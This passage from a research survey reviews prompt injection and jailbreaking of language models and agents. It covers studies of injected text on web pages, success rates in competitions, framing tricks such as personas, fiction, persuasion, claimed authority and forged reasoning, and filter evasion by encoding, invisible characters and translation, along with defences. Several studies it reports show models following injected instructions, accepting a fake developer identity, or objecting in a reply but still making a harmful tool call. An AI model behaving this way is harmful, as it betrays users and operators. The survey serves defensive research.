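The totals also depend on whether a study counts injections or sites. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. The most common, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Another, a request for a story, appears 1,463 times but on only two hosts, so one site owner can change the number of injections considerably. Collections of individual cases can also overlap. Unit 42's report and Sewani's both include the page with the $5,000 payment.

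Where researchers look affects how much of the injected text seems to be hidden. In the larger study, Khodayari and colleagues classify about 87% of the injections they found as invisible to human visitors, but Unit 42 found that visible plain text was the most common placement. About half of the injections in the larger study are in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. Unit 42's categories don't include headers.

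Labels can mislead too. Unit 42 reports that 85.2% of the texts use social engineering, 7.0% imitate data formats such as JSON, and 2.1% give instructions in several languages. The first figure includes texts that don't try to persuade the model, such as the cabbage request, which only tells it to ignore its instructions and print a word. Damianakis and Psounis would call that instruction manipulation. Khodayari and colleagues found a direct attempt to replace the model's task in 99% of their texts, and their published counts imply that at most 23% use pressure from a claimed authority. The two teams may well have found similar texts and described them differently.

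All three searches probably miss a lot. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login, including most social media, and no web archive contains private emails or company documents. A search for known phrases also misses attacks with unusual wording, including those disguised to avoid such a search. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound.

### From an attempt to a successful attack

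An instruction injected into a web page can cause harm only if an AI system visits the page, passes the text to its model, follows the instruction and is able to do what it asks. The web searches establish only that the text exists. Unit 42 describes a scam advertisement whose page contains 24 injection attempts aimed at automated reviewers, but it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working advertisement checker.

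Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models follow the injected texts they had collected. They took 100 different texts, gave the page containing each one to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 trials. They counted an attack as successful if the model followed the injected instruction instead of summarising the page, and they checked every answer by hand.

Attacks succeeded in only 81 trials, or 1.6%. The highest success rate was 8%, for small models reading pages as plain text. Commercial models whose makers don't publish their size followed the instruction in 0.6% of trials and pointed out the injection in about a quarter. In six trials, the model recognised the attack but followed the instruction anyway, for instance by switching to German.

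The success rate varied widely by format. Across all the models, it was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for HTML and 0.2% for the raw server response. Khodayari and colleagues think HTML helps models resist the injection because it shows them that the text was hidden. This is plausible, but other differences between the formats may also have affected the rates. HTML and raw responses caused errors in 20% and 26% of trials, mostly because the input was too long for the model. Also, by the researchers' description, only the raw format includes HTTP headers. If some of the 100 texts came from headers, the models never received them in the other three formats, so those trials could not have succeeded.

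Summarising was also an easy task to protect, because the model had no tools for making payments or deleting anything. Competitions give a better idea of what determined people can achieve against agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it.

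Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. Participants could see the conversation so far, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could keep trying. Real attackers rarely have all these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

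An earlier competition allows a comparison by aim. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and gives these average success rates:

| Aim | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of confidentiality | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |

The averages are well above the 3.4% that the competition's raw totals imply, so they are more useful for comparing aims than for estimating the chance that any one attempt works. In indirect injection, attacks seeking prohibited actions or breaches of confidentiality succeeded about twice as often as those seeking prohibited content. These results suggest that data theft is rare on the web for some reason other than difficulty. Perhaps few agents with valuable access were reading public pages when researchers searched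 them, or perhaps serious attackers prefer emails and documents that the searches couldn't reach.

Test sets have yet another mix of aims. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting injections in web pages, contains 38,675 attacked pages. Of these, 43% are aimed at an unauthorised action and 18% at data theft, which accounts for only 0.1% of Khodayari and colleagues' collection. A benchmark can reasonably emphasise serious attacks, but a detector's score on it doesn't show how well the detector would handle the pranks and anti-scraping notices that make up most real cases.

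Recorded incidents are scarce as well. OWASP collected 7,714 AI-related security incidents for its 2026 list, according to Cyber Security News, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Coker reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. It came first because OWASP gives about 75% of the weight to a vote among practitioners. OWASP argues that companies work hard to stop injection, so fewer clear cases reach public databases. The count could be low for that reason or because successful attacks are rare, and the incident data can't distinguish the two explanations.

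### Whether anyone can observe intent

Every percentage for an aim depends on someone's judgement about what the attacker wanted. Lu argues this is unavoidable, since an analyst has to infer the objective from the system's behaviour unless the attacker states it. A demand to ignore earlier instructions shows little about the aim by itself, since it could come before a request for a password, a phishing email or a poem.

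The web searches support Lu's point. Most of the matches in Google's first attempts were research papers and articles about prompt injection. Sewani had the same problem, because security writers quote the phrases that attackers use. Real injections can be just as hard to judge. Khodayari and colleagues count requests for random numbers as offensive, but a site owner who wants to spoil the data of unwelcome scrapers might call the same request self-defence. Unit 42 rates a command to delete a database as critical because of the damage it could do. That is compatible with Google's view that most of the destructive commands it found were experiments or pranks, which is a guess about motive.

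Researchers who build detectors don't need to know what the attacker wanted, because they compare what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) defines an injection as text that specifies a task, t_adv, different from the user's task, t_u. Such text counts as an injection even if its author was joking. A defence that refuses everything also fails, because it leaves the user's task undone.

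*PlanGuard* (2026) uses a separate planner that receives only the user's instruction and a list of the available tools, so injected text can't influence it. The planner produces the set of actions the task should require, and PlanGuard compares each action the agent attempts with this set. If the agent uses the right tool with unexpected details, a language model decides whether the difference is harmless, such as "lastweek" for "last_week", or a sign of an attack. *AttriGuard* (2026) compares the agent's actions with those of a second, "shadow" agent. For example, it would block a visit to a malicious site if the user had asked for a different one.

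*AlignSentinel* (2026) applies the idea to text instead of actions. It sorts inputs into instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that fit it, and text without instructions. The second category matters for cases like the programmer's README file, where flagging every instruction would interfere with the task.

This approach replaces one inference with an easier one, because the user is a known person who has stated a request. However, the request is rarely complete. *AgentTracer* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a quarterly report to an auditor. The user supplies the auditor's email address but doesn't mention the folders the agent may need to search or the files it may need to open. *SIEVE* (2025) also starts from a graph of expected actions, but reports that treating the graph as a fixed plan would be too restrictive, since an agent often has good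 reason to change course. Someone or something still has to judge whether a departure from the plan is legitimate.

The comparison works best when the attacker wants something obviously unrelated to the user's request, such as a payment when the user asked for a recipe. It is harder when the harmful action resembles the task. Dziemian and colleagues chose such actions for their competition. In one scenario, a user asks for help with urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, which looks like part of the email management the user asked for.

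Manipulated judgements are even harder to detect. The recruiter who receives the designer's portfolio asks for a rating, and the assistant gives one. Every action matches the request, so a detector would have to work out that the rating is too high.

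## Framing: role-play, fiction, claimed authority and imitated formatting

In the hidden sentence, the designer requests a high rating but gives the hiring assistant no reason to grant it. Framing supplies a reason, or changes the situation so that none seems necessary. The designer could keep the same request and cast the assistant as a critic who admires everything, set the review in a story where every candidate is a genius, claim that the head of recruitment has already approved the rating, or imitate the layout of a message from the recruiter.

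Damianakis and Psounis trace each kind of framing to something the model learned in training and name the defences that target it. They put roles and fiction in one class, but the table below lists them separately.

| Framing | What it changes | Habit it draws on | Proposed counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A role for the model | Who is answering | Skill at playing characters | Limits on the roles a model will accept |
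| A fictional or hypothetical setting | Which world's rules apply | The same skill, and caution learned mainly in the ordinary assistant setting | Training the model to judge a request alike inside and outside the story |
| A reason to comply | Whether obeying seems justified | Helpfulness, and sensitivity to social pressure absorbed from human writing | Training against persuasion, and checking authority outside the prompt |
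| Imitated formatting | Who seems to be speaking | Trust in the layout of a conversation | Marking data clearly and keeping it apart from instructions |

### A role for the model

Developers often give models roles, such as a patient maths tutor. An attacker does the same, but picks a character who would agree to the request. The best-known examples are the early "DAN" ("Do Anything Now") prompts, in which ChatGPT users told the model to play an AI without rules.

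A language model can play many characters because it first learns to continue all kinds of text. Later training makes one character, the helpful and harmless assistant, its default. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied how firmly three open models keep to that default. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The researchers recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes, and averaged them into one vector per role. The vectors differed most in how closely the role resembled the ordinary assistant, with evaluators and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The researchers call the direction from the average role to the default assistant the Assistant Axis.

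They then tested 1,100 pairings of a hostile persona with a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the persona, and 0.5% to 4.5% without it. Pushing the activations toward the assistant end made harmful answers less common, which is good evidence that the change of character was part of the cause. But the personas were in the system prompt, where an attacker normally can't write. The same role would probably work less often in a user's message or on a web page.

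The choice of character also matters. In another experiment, a model playing a role was asked an innocent question and then a harmful one. The further its first answer was from the assistant end, the more often its second answer was harmful, though the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Leaving the default character seems to remove a protection without causing harm by itself.

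Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, stops the model from moving too far from the assistant. If h is an activation, v is the Assistant Axis and τ is a chosen minimum, the method replaces h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how assistant-like the activation is. If it is below τ, the formula raises it to τ; otherwise, nothing changes. Lu and colleagues report results for two models, in which the method cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores for instruction following, knowledge, maths or emotional intelligence. With initial success rates like those above, roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks would still work. Only someone who runs the model can apply the method.

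Ready-made persona prompts have become much less effective. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses jailbreak conversations in which role-play was the most common ingredient of combined attacks, with 331 uses, and DAN prompts succeeded 31.8% of the time. Ye and colleagues cite success rates of only 0% to 4% for plain harmful requests and standard jailbreaks on six OpenAI models from 2025, including GPT-5. Their jailbreak figures come from OpenAI's own reports and aren't specific to DAN. They also don't show that models resist role-play in general, since the models may only recognise famous prompts.

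Attackers who face a live defence also seem to rely less on roles. Damianakis and Psounis found a role or another invented scenario in 14% of the attack texts from ready-made test sets, but in only 4% of a sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition against a defended email assistant. The attackers may have been responding to the defences, or a character may not help much in an email.

### A fictional or hypothetical setting

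A fictional framing can change the setting in which the model evaluates a request without giving the model a new role. A novelist may need a convincing villain, and a teacher may need a hypothetical case, so a model that refused every dark story would be a poor writing assistant. But if a character recites working instructions, a reader can still follow them.

If models comply because they believe a scenario is imaginary, telling them it is real should make them refuse. *VirtualCrime* (2026), a study of how models behave in simulated crimes, tested this on eight models. Each model was told that a user carries out its plans in the real world, that it bears responsibility, both, or neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused in 4.5% of runs with neither claim and in 73.2% of runs with the responsibility claim and the more widely believed of two reality claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 already refused in 91.8%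 of runs with neither claim. The other six models never refused.

The models also rated how credible they found the claim that the plans were real. DeepSeek-R1 rated one version credible in 94.5% of runs and still never refused. Sonnet 4.5 almost never rated the claim credible, yet it refused far more often when the claim was included. Whether a model believed the claim therefore doesn't explain much of the difference between models. Some may refuse because the wording makes the danger more prominent, while others apparently never learned to refuse the task.

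A fictional setting is also likely to fail when a model's refusal depends on what its answer would contain. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) rewrote 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models no longer refused in 263 cases. Jordan didn't test fiction, but the result suggests that these refusals depended more on the kind of answer requested than on the subject. A story that must include working instructions still requires that kind of answer, which both the model and an output filter can detect.

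### A reason to comply

An attacker may claim to be in charge, invent an emergency or give an innocent purpose for the request. These appeals try to make compliance seem justified without giving the model a new role or a fictional setting. They rely on the model's training to be helpful, and perhaps on the many examples in human writing of people deferring to experts or doing favours for relatives.

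The largest controlled test is by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They asked three models that reason before answering (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) for help making six regulated substances. For each of seven principles from the psychology of persuasion, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a similar one that didn't. They ran every combination of model, substance and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another model judged the answers, and the table gives the average compliance.

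| Principle | What the persuasive version changed | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already answered a milder request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has gone to more trouble for the model | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | The system is about to shut down | 54% | 63% |
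| Social proof | Other students commonly look into the same thing | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A sister asks instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |

Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Without the commitment principle, the mean increase falls from 16 percentage points to about 12. Commitment also needs an earlier exchange, so it belongs partly with gradual persuasion over many turns.

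The experiment shows that these wording changes affect compliance, but it doesn't isolate the seven principles. In the authority test, for example, both prompts cast the model as a student in a scene, so the 10-point increase measures the effect of a famous character within a fiction. The scarcity test is written as a request to a piece of software, which adds imitated formatting. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking. The base rates aren't typical, because the researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

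Persuasion used to have larger effects. Zeng and colleagues reported in 2024 that a set of 40 persuasion techniques succeeded more than 92% of the time against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the preliminary version of the Meincke study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from about 33% to 72%. These studies used different requests, so their figures don't form a clean trend, but persuasion raises compliance much less on the newer models. It can fail because the model recognises it. In the 2026 study, models sometimes remarked in their reasoning that the user was flattering them.

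The operator's instructions can also make these appeals less effective. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models unethical workplace requests along with tools that could carry them out. Five of the six versions of each request added a sentence of pressure, such as an order from a superior, a deadline or a claim of prior approval. Averaged over all versions, the models took the harmful action in 2.76% of trials when the system prompt instructed them to weigh requests carefully and refuse harmful ones, and in 13.64% when it didn't. In 8.57% of the cases with a substantive tool call, the model objected or refused in its reply but still made a harmful call.

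A pretext can have an even larger effect than pressure. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to write deliberately fallacious arguments and varied the stated purpose. When asked for personal attacks on a named opponent, the models refused nearly every time if the request was direct or political, but almost never if it was presented as coaching. The subject of the argument had little effect, with average refusal rates for the 80 claims in the test ranging only from 19.3% to 30.3%. The study's conclusion that refusal depends on surface features of the request is fair, but purpose is also a legitimate consideration. A debating coach has a good reason to want bad arguments as practice material, but the model cannot check whether the person is a coach.

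Claims of authority have the same problem. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an unauthorised user asked models that were evaluating job applicants to drop a mandatory qualification for one candidate and shortlist that person. When nothing in the prompt showed where the request came from, the models complied 65% of the time, even though the user hadn't claimed any authority. They complied much more readily with users who had a valid identifier than with ordinary users, so they can use an identifier to tell users apart, but this protects the employer only if attackers can't produce one.

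A claim that someone else has approved an action can also work. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents' compliance with a rule fell sharply across the board when the text contained a manager's authorisation to break it. Agents were substantially better at resisting a manager's later order when they were instructed at the start to resist such pressure. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested models that approve or reject requests, in some cases with a note that a supervisor had authorised the action. One condition explicitly marked the note as unverified. For one of the nine models, the average probability of approving a harmful request ranged from 0.12 to 0.35 across the four conditions.

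A model that rejects an unsupported claim of authority may later accept it on the basis of a test the model wrote itself. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five models that the user was one of their developers, and all five replied that they couldn't verify this. The researchers then asked each model to devise a test of the claim. Claude declined. ChatGPT set questions but maintained that the answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although they had received no outside evidence.

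In this small staged study, the false identity did little damage. It gave the user no new permissions, according to Qwen's and Mistral's responses, and Llama still refused to reveal secrets. But an application that saved the model's judgment of the user's identity as fact could grant real access because of the mistake. Abbas and Xu therefore argue that identity must come from a security component outside the conversation, such as an authenticated login.

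### Text that imitates a trusted source

Imitated formatting makes text seem to come from a more trusted part of the conversation. It includes fake role tags, invented earlier replies and fake tool results. Training teaches a model to treat each part of a conversation differently, and the attacker copies the features that distinguish the parts. Damianakis and Psounis found imitated formatting in 35% of the texts from ready-made test sets but in 76% of the LLMail-Inject sample, so attackers facing a real defence relied on it heavily.

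Beyond the gardening conversation, Ye and colleagues found evidence that models recognise a speaker by style in 200 real conversations. They put the user's words inside tags that marked them as tool output, but in four open models the classifier still registered those words as user text at 76% to 88%. A sentence that sounds like a user's request therefore still registers mostly as user text when it arrives in a web page.

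To test the consequences, the researchers forged the model's own reasoning. Models normally act on the conclusions in their working notes. The researchers had a second model write a passage in the style of these notes, concluding that the request was acceptable, and placed it in the user's message. On 313 harmful requests, the forged notes succeeded more than 80% of the time against OpenAI's two open models and o4-mini, and 17% to 52% of the time against three versions of GPT-5.

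In another test, an agent summarising a web page had access to a private file. A fake user command in the page made the agent upload the file in 0% to 2% of attempts for most models, and in 26% for the smallest open model. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%.

Two further tests help explain why. In one, the researchers replaced plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as a permission that depended on the colour of the user's shirt. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. In the other, they kept the argument but rephrased it without the typical style of the model's notes, and success fell from 61% to 10%.

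The classifier scored the forged notes at 79% as the model's own reasoning, higher than the model's genuine reasoning at 68%. The rephrased notes scored only 29%. Across 626 attempts, the attack's success rate rose from 9% for the text that scored lowest to 90% for the text that scored highest.

Imitation fails when it doesn't match the style the model associates with the trusted source, or when the model has learned to recognise that particular trick. Training against known tricks has a drawback, because a model trained to discount anything that resembles its own reasoning would have to discount its real reasoning too. Marking data clearly helps only if it changes how the model represents the text internally, and Ye and colleagues propose using their classifiers to check whether a defence does that.

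### Where the four kinds meet

The designer's page can give a reason to comply by stating in prose that the head of recruitment approved the rating, or it can imitate a system message by putting the same approval inside a fake system tag. Many attacks do both. Damianakis and Psounis analyse one template from AgentDojo, a widely used test for agents, that claims in prose to come from the user and wraps the claim in a tag that presents it as an important notice.

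Roles similarly divide into those given to the model, such as the admiring critic, and claims of authority, such as a designer claiming to be the company's chief executive. The distinction matters for defence because software can check who the speaker is, but a character the model plays gives it nothing to check. Saban also separates the two, listing personas under role-playing and claimed privileges under false context.

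Stated purposes can also look like fictions. "This is for a safety course" claims a real-world reason to comply, while a safety course in an imaginary city is a fictional setting. A claim that the model has switched to a special mode also counts as a setting.

These rules separate kinds of text that the model may treat alike. Ye and colleagues put the same command in 212 templates, some of which stated in ordinary words that the text came from the user. Those templates made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% when the researchers ranked them by how strongly the command registered as user text. A plain statement about the source apparently affected the model in much the same way as a real tag.

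This result casts some doubt on the distinction between claimed authority and imitated formatting. Damianakis and Psounis would merge two classes if models handled both in a single decision, and the result suggests that models may do so for statements about who is speaking. It doesn't extend to other social engineering, such as flattery or urgency, which doesn't involve the speaker's identity. Broad statistics, such as Unit 42's 85.2% for social engineering, can't separate these cases.

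### Copying people or mistaking the speaker

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman". They suggest that models learn from human text how people respond to authority, commitment and group loyalty, and that training on human feedback then rewards socially agreeable answers. Ye and colleagues instead propose that the attack works because the model mistakes untrusted text for a trusted speaker's words or its own reasoning.

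Mistaken identity can't easily explain the persuasion results. In Meincke's unity test, both prompts come from the user and differ only in whether a sister or a stranger makes the request within the scene. A model that identified the user perfectly could still respond to that difference. Persuasion can't explain why forged reasoning works equally well with an absurd argument, or why its success collapses when the same argument is rewritten without its original style.

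Some evidence also counts against a simple version of the copying explanation. Jordan tested the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. In the original experiment on people, this raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%. Jordan tried it on nine models with 60 requests for a negative opinion about a type of institution. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the smaller requests when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the larger one. Three other Anthropic models also became more compliant, but compliance fell by 15.5 percentage points on GPT-5.6, 16 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The remaining two barely changed.

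If all models copied the usual human response, they should have moved in the same direction. Jordan suggests instead that models' later answers tend to stay consistent with their earlier refusal, but that models differ in how broadly they apply that refusal. The copying explanation could still hold if people also resist a tactic once they notice it, and if each company's training strengthens different human patterns. Both additions are plausible, but they make the explanation harder to test.

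Some model behaviour that looks human may be recall. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested a classic bias in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. When the prompt named the effect, gpt-oss-120B chose the safe option 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses. When the prompt didn't name it, the difference almost disappeared. The model seems to have reproduced a textbook result without having the bias. Meincke's prompts don't name the principle they use, so this objection doesn't apply to them directly. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) raises a related doubt about tests of peer pressure. According to its title, most of the conformity they measure appears without any speaker to conform to.

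Mistaken identity is the better-supported explanation for indirect injection, because changing a text's style or stated source changes both the internal measurement and the success rate. But the classifier results come from only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may differ. Models also respond to social cues in direct requests. This may be because they copy people, but it could also be because training rewards attention to context, and an attacker can supply false context.

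Success rates alone make it hard to separate these explanations, as one small experiment shows. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) compared four wordings of an injected instruction, with 20 trials each. An authoritative wording succeeded 60% of the time and a neutral one 25%, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The authoritative wording might have worked as social pressure, or it might have sounded more like it came from someone the agent should obey. The neutral wording's successes show that an injection can work without an appeal to authority.

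A better test would vary the reason and the apparent source separately, and measure who the model identifies as the speaker. If attacks work because the model misidentifies the speaker, claiming authority should help only to the extent that it increases misidentification, and a silly reason should work as well as a good one. If they work because models copy people, good reasons should work better even when the model identifies the speaker correctly.

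Conditions that weaken a technique on people should then weaken it on models too. Door-in-the-face is a convenient test, because with people the effect reverses when someone else makes the second request after the first person has left. Running the same tests on models before and after assistant training would also show whether the response comes from human text or from later feedback. Ye and colleagues have already compared absurd with plausible reasons in tests of forged reasoning, but the comparison still needs repeating for authority claimed in ordinary prose.

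## Filter evasion: encoding, translation and altered text

A persuasive framing doesn't help an attacker if a filter blocks the text before the model reads it. Filter evasion changes the form of the text to get it past the filter. This can work because a filter and a model can interpret the same text differently. Suppose a web page contains a hidden request in Swahili for a flan recipe. A filter trained mostly on English may let the request through, while the assistant understands it and adds the recipe to its summary of the page.

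A filter and the model it protects process text differently because they do different jobs. A filter has to check every message quickly and with little compute, so it is usually a much smaller model with narrower training. It may also receive only the question or only the answer. Damianakis and Psounis observe that detectors often classify only plain English text. They found disguised text in only 5.4% of the templates from ready-made test sets, nearly always alongside another kind of manipulation, though attackers who face a live defence use it much more.

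### Human readers, filters and safety training

An attacker may want to hide text from a person, a filter or the model's own safety training. Many tricks on web pages, such as the designer's white letters, hide text only from the person, so a filter that reads the page still receives ordinary words.

To get past a filter, an attacker has to change the text so that the filter labels it harmless but the model can still read it. An attack on safety training may not involve a filter at all. It works by putting the text in a form that the training didn't cover, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation.

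A single change can work on all three. A person won't notice invisible characters, a filter may misread them, and the model's safety training may never have covered them. Most experiments test only one of these effects, however, so a high miss rate for a filter doesn't mean that the model behind it would have followed the injected instructions.

### Five families of disguise

The published families differ in why a filter misses the text and in what would fix the problem.

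| Kind of change | Why a filter may miss it | When the model fails to read it | What narrows the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, such as a cipher | The familiar words are gone | It can't decode the text, or makes mistakes on the way | Decoding the text before inspection |
| Altered or invisible characters | The filter breaks the text into unfamiliar tokens | Its own tokens lose or garble the characters | Converting characters to a standard form |
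| Another language | The filter's training was mostly in English | It barely knows the language | Training the filter on more languages |
| Text split into pieces | Each piece looks harmless alone | It loses track of the pieces | Inspecting the whole exchange |
| Rewording, such as verse | The text resembles harmless writing | It misses the metaphor | Training on reworded examples, and inspecting the answer |

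Damianakis and Psounis include three more techniques in this class: burying an instruction in unrelated text, attaching a meaningless string, and writing the instruction as data or program code. One of the defences they list, a perplexity filter, measures how improbable text is. It is suited to detecting meaningless strings but is little use against a fluent poem.

### Encodings and altered characters

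Encoded requests were among the early jailbreaks of 2023, when the usual target was the model's safety training. More recent work tests the filters. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) examined five downloadable classifiers and one commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield. They altered the characters in 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks in 12 ways, such as adding accents or substituting lookalike letters, and recorded how often each guardrail labelled the altered text harmless. The table gives the averages over all the changes.

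| Guardrail | Altered injections missed | Altered jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 72% | 60% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 70% | 73% |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guard | Not tested | 73% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77% | 51% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20% | Not tested |
| Vijil | 88% | 92% |

Average miss rates for individual changes ranged from 8% to 100%. The guardrails did poorly, but a miss means only that the guardrail passed the text, so these rates don't show whether a model could read the altered text or would have followed it. They may also include attacks that the guardrail would have missed without any alteration. The products may have changed since, because the researchers reported the weaknesses to vendors between February 2024 and April 2025.

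Protect AI's two versions suggest that a vendor can close much of this gap in one revision. But the improvement was narrow, and the second version missed 68% of the injections when algorithms swapped or misspelled individual words instead.

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested whether models follow instructions written in invisible characters. Each test was a trivia question with a hidden, harmless instruction to give a different answer. Graves collected 8,308 replies from five OpenAI and Anthropic models and counted a reply as a success only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one.

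Without help, the models followed the instruction hidden in invisible text at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%. When the system prompt also explained the encoding, the rate reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding. An attacker who controls only a web page can't add that explanation to the system prompt, so Graves treats the high figures as a measure of what models can decode. Newer models may need less help to follow such instructions.

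The experiment also shows how tools can widen the reading gap: a model that can't decode a text by reading it may still write a short program that does, while the filter in front of it can't. Graves prefers to remove the suspicious characters before the text reaches the model. This is better than cleaning only the filter's copy because the filter and the model then work from the same text. But some Indian scripts and many emoji need invisible joining characters, so removing them all would damage ordinary messages. Graves recommends looking for the specific patterns that encodings produce.

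### Other languages

In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that translating a harmful request into a language with little text online, such as Swahili or Javanese, often got it past the safety training of models including GPT-4. The finding no longer holds for every model, though people still repeat it as a general rule.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 315 harmful requests in 10 languages on models from five companies. They ran the models at several settings, 61 configurations in all, and collected about 1.9 million responses. In 22 configurations, including all 16 from Grok and all four from DeepSeek, the model gave unsafe answers most often in English. Grok's average rate of unsafe answers was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models were closer to the older pattern, often doing worst in Swahili or Javanese.

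A model might refuse a question in Bengali because it didn't understand it, so the researchers checked Grok's replies for signs of incomprehension. They found such signs in only 2.2% of the replies, too few to explain the difference.

Their analysis separates several reasons why a model might fail in a particular language. It estimates the probability of a safe answer as follows:

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

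Here θⱼ is model j's general safety and δⱼL is how much that changes in language L. The difficulty of request i is βᵢ, the general difficulty of the language is γL, and τᵢL is any extra difficulty the request has in that language. The factor αᵢ reflects how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ turns the total into a probability. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but some of the most extreme values came from serious mistranslations, so part of an apparent weakness in a language can be due to bad test data.

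Filters seem to depend on English more consistently than models' own refusals do. On *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, guard models from every family tested scored highest in English. The paper warns that English tests overstate the protection that speakers of other languages get.

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), of the security company Kontext, ran a more controlled test. They studied guards that compare an agent's next action with the user's request and block the action if it looks unsafe. They translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The agent's actions, the tool results and the correct verdicts stayed the same for all 1,220 steps, so a changed verdict had to come from the language of the request or the guard's own inconsistency. To measure that inconsistency, they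 also tested a version that differed from the original only in its spaces.

Small guards tended to miss more attacks, while mid-sized guards tended to block more harmless steps. With requests in Amharic, the small Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 percentage points fewer attacks than in English. The larger Nemotron 3.5 30B caught slightly more attacks but also blocked 5.0 points more harmless steps. Every significant loss in detection was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The most capable commercial models changed by about a point at most.

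Gemini 3.8 Flash's stable result is less reassuring than it looks, because the model gave identical verdicts when the researchers withheld the user's request. Translating the request was therefore unlikely to affect its verdicts. A guard that ignores the request also can't distinguish a payment the user asked for from one that only the attacker wants.

The errors were concentrated in a few long requests. After one of them was translated into Turkish, the guard TS-Guard blocked 92% of its steps, up from 12%. Many of the additional changes in verdict came at steps where the agent's notes repeated the request in English, so the guards may have been reacting to the mismatch between the two languages. Demirkiran and Ernstberger noticed this pattern after the fact and didn't test it separately. An attacker seldom chooses the language a user writes in, so these results are better evidence of weaker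 protection for people who don't write in English than of a method of attack.

The obvious remedy is to train guards on more languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard for 100 languages. Its developers grouped similar languages together, then trained the guard on translated examples in only 13, assuming that what it learned in one language would carry over to similar ones. *Exstill* (2026) compares its developers' own guards with four public ones. On prompts in French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese, five of the six guards had detection scores between 83 and 88, and the sixth scored 56. Widely used languages therefore no longer need to be a large gap in detection, if the operator picks the right guard.

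### Verse and other rewording

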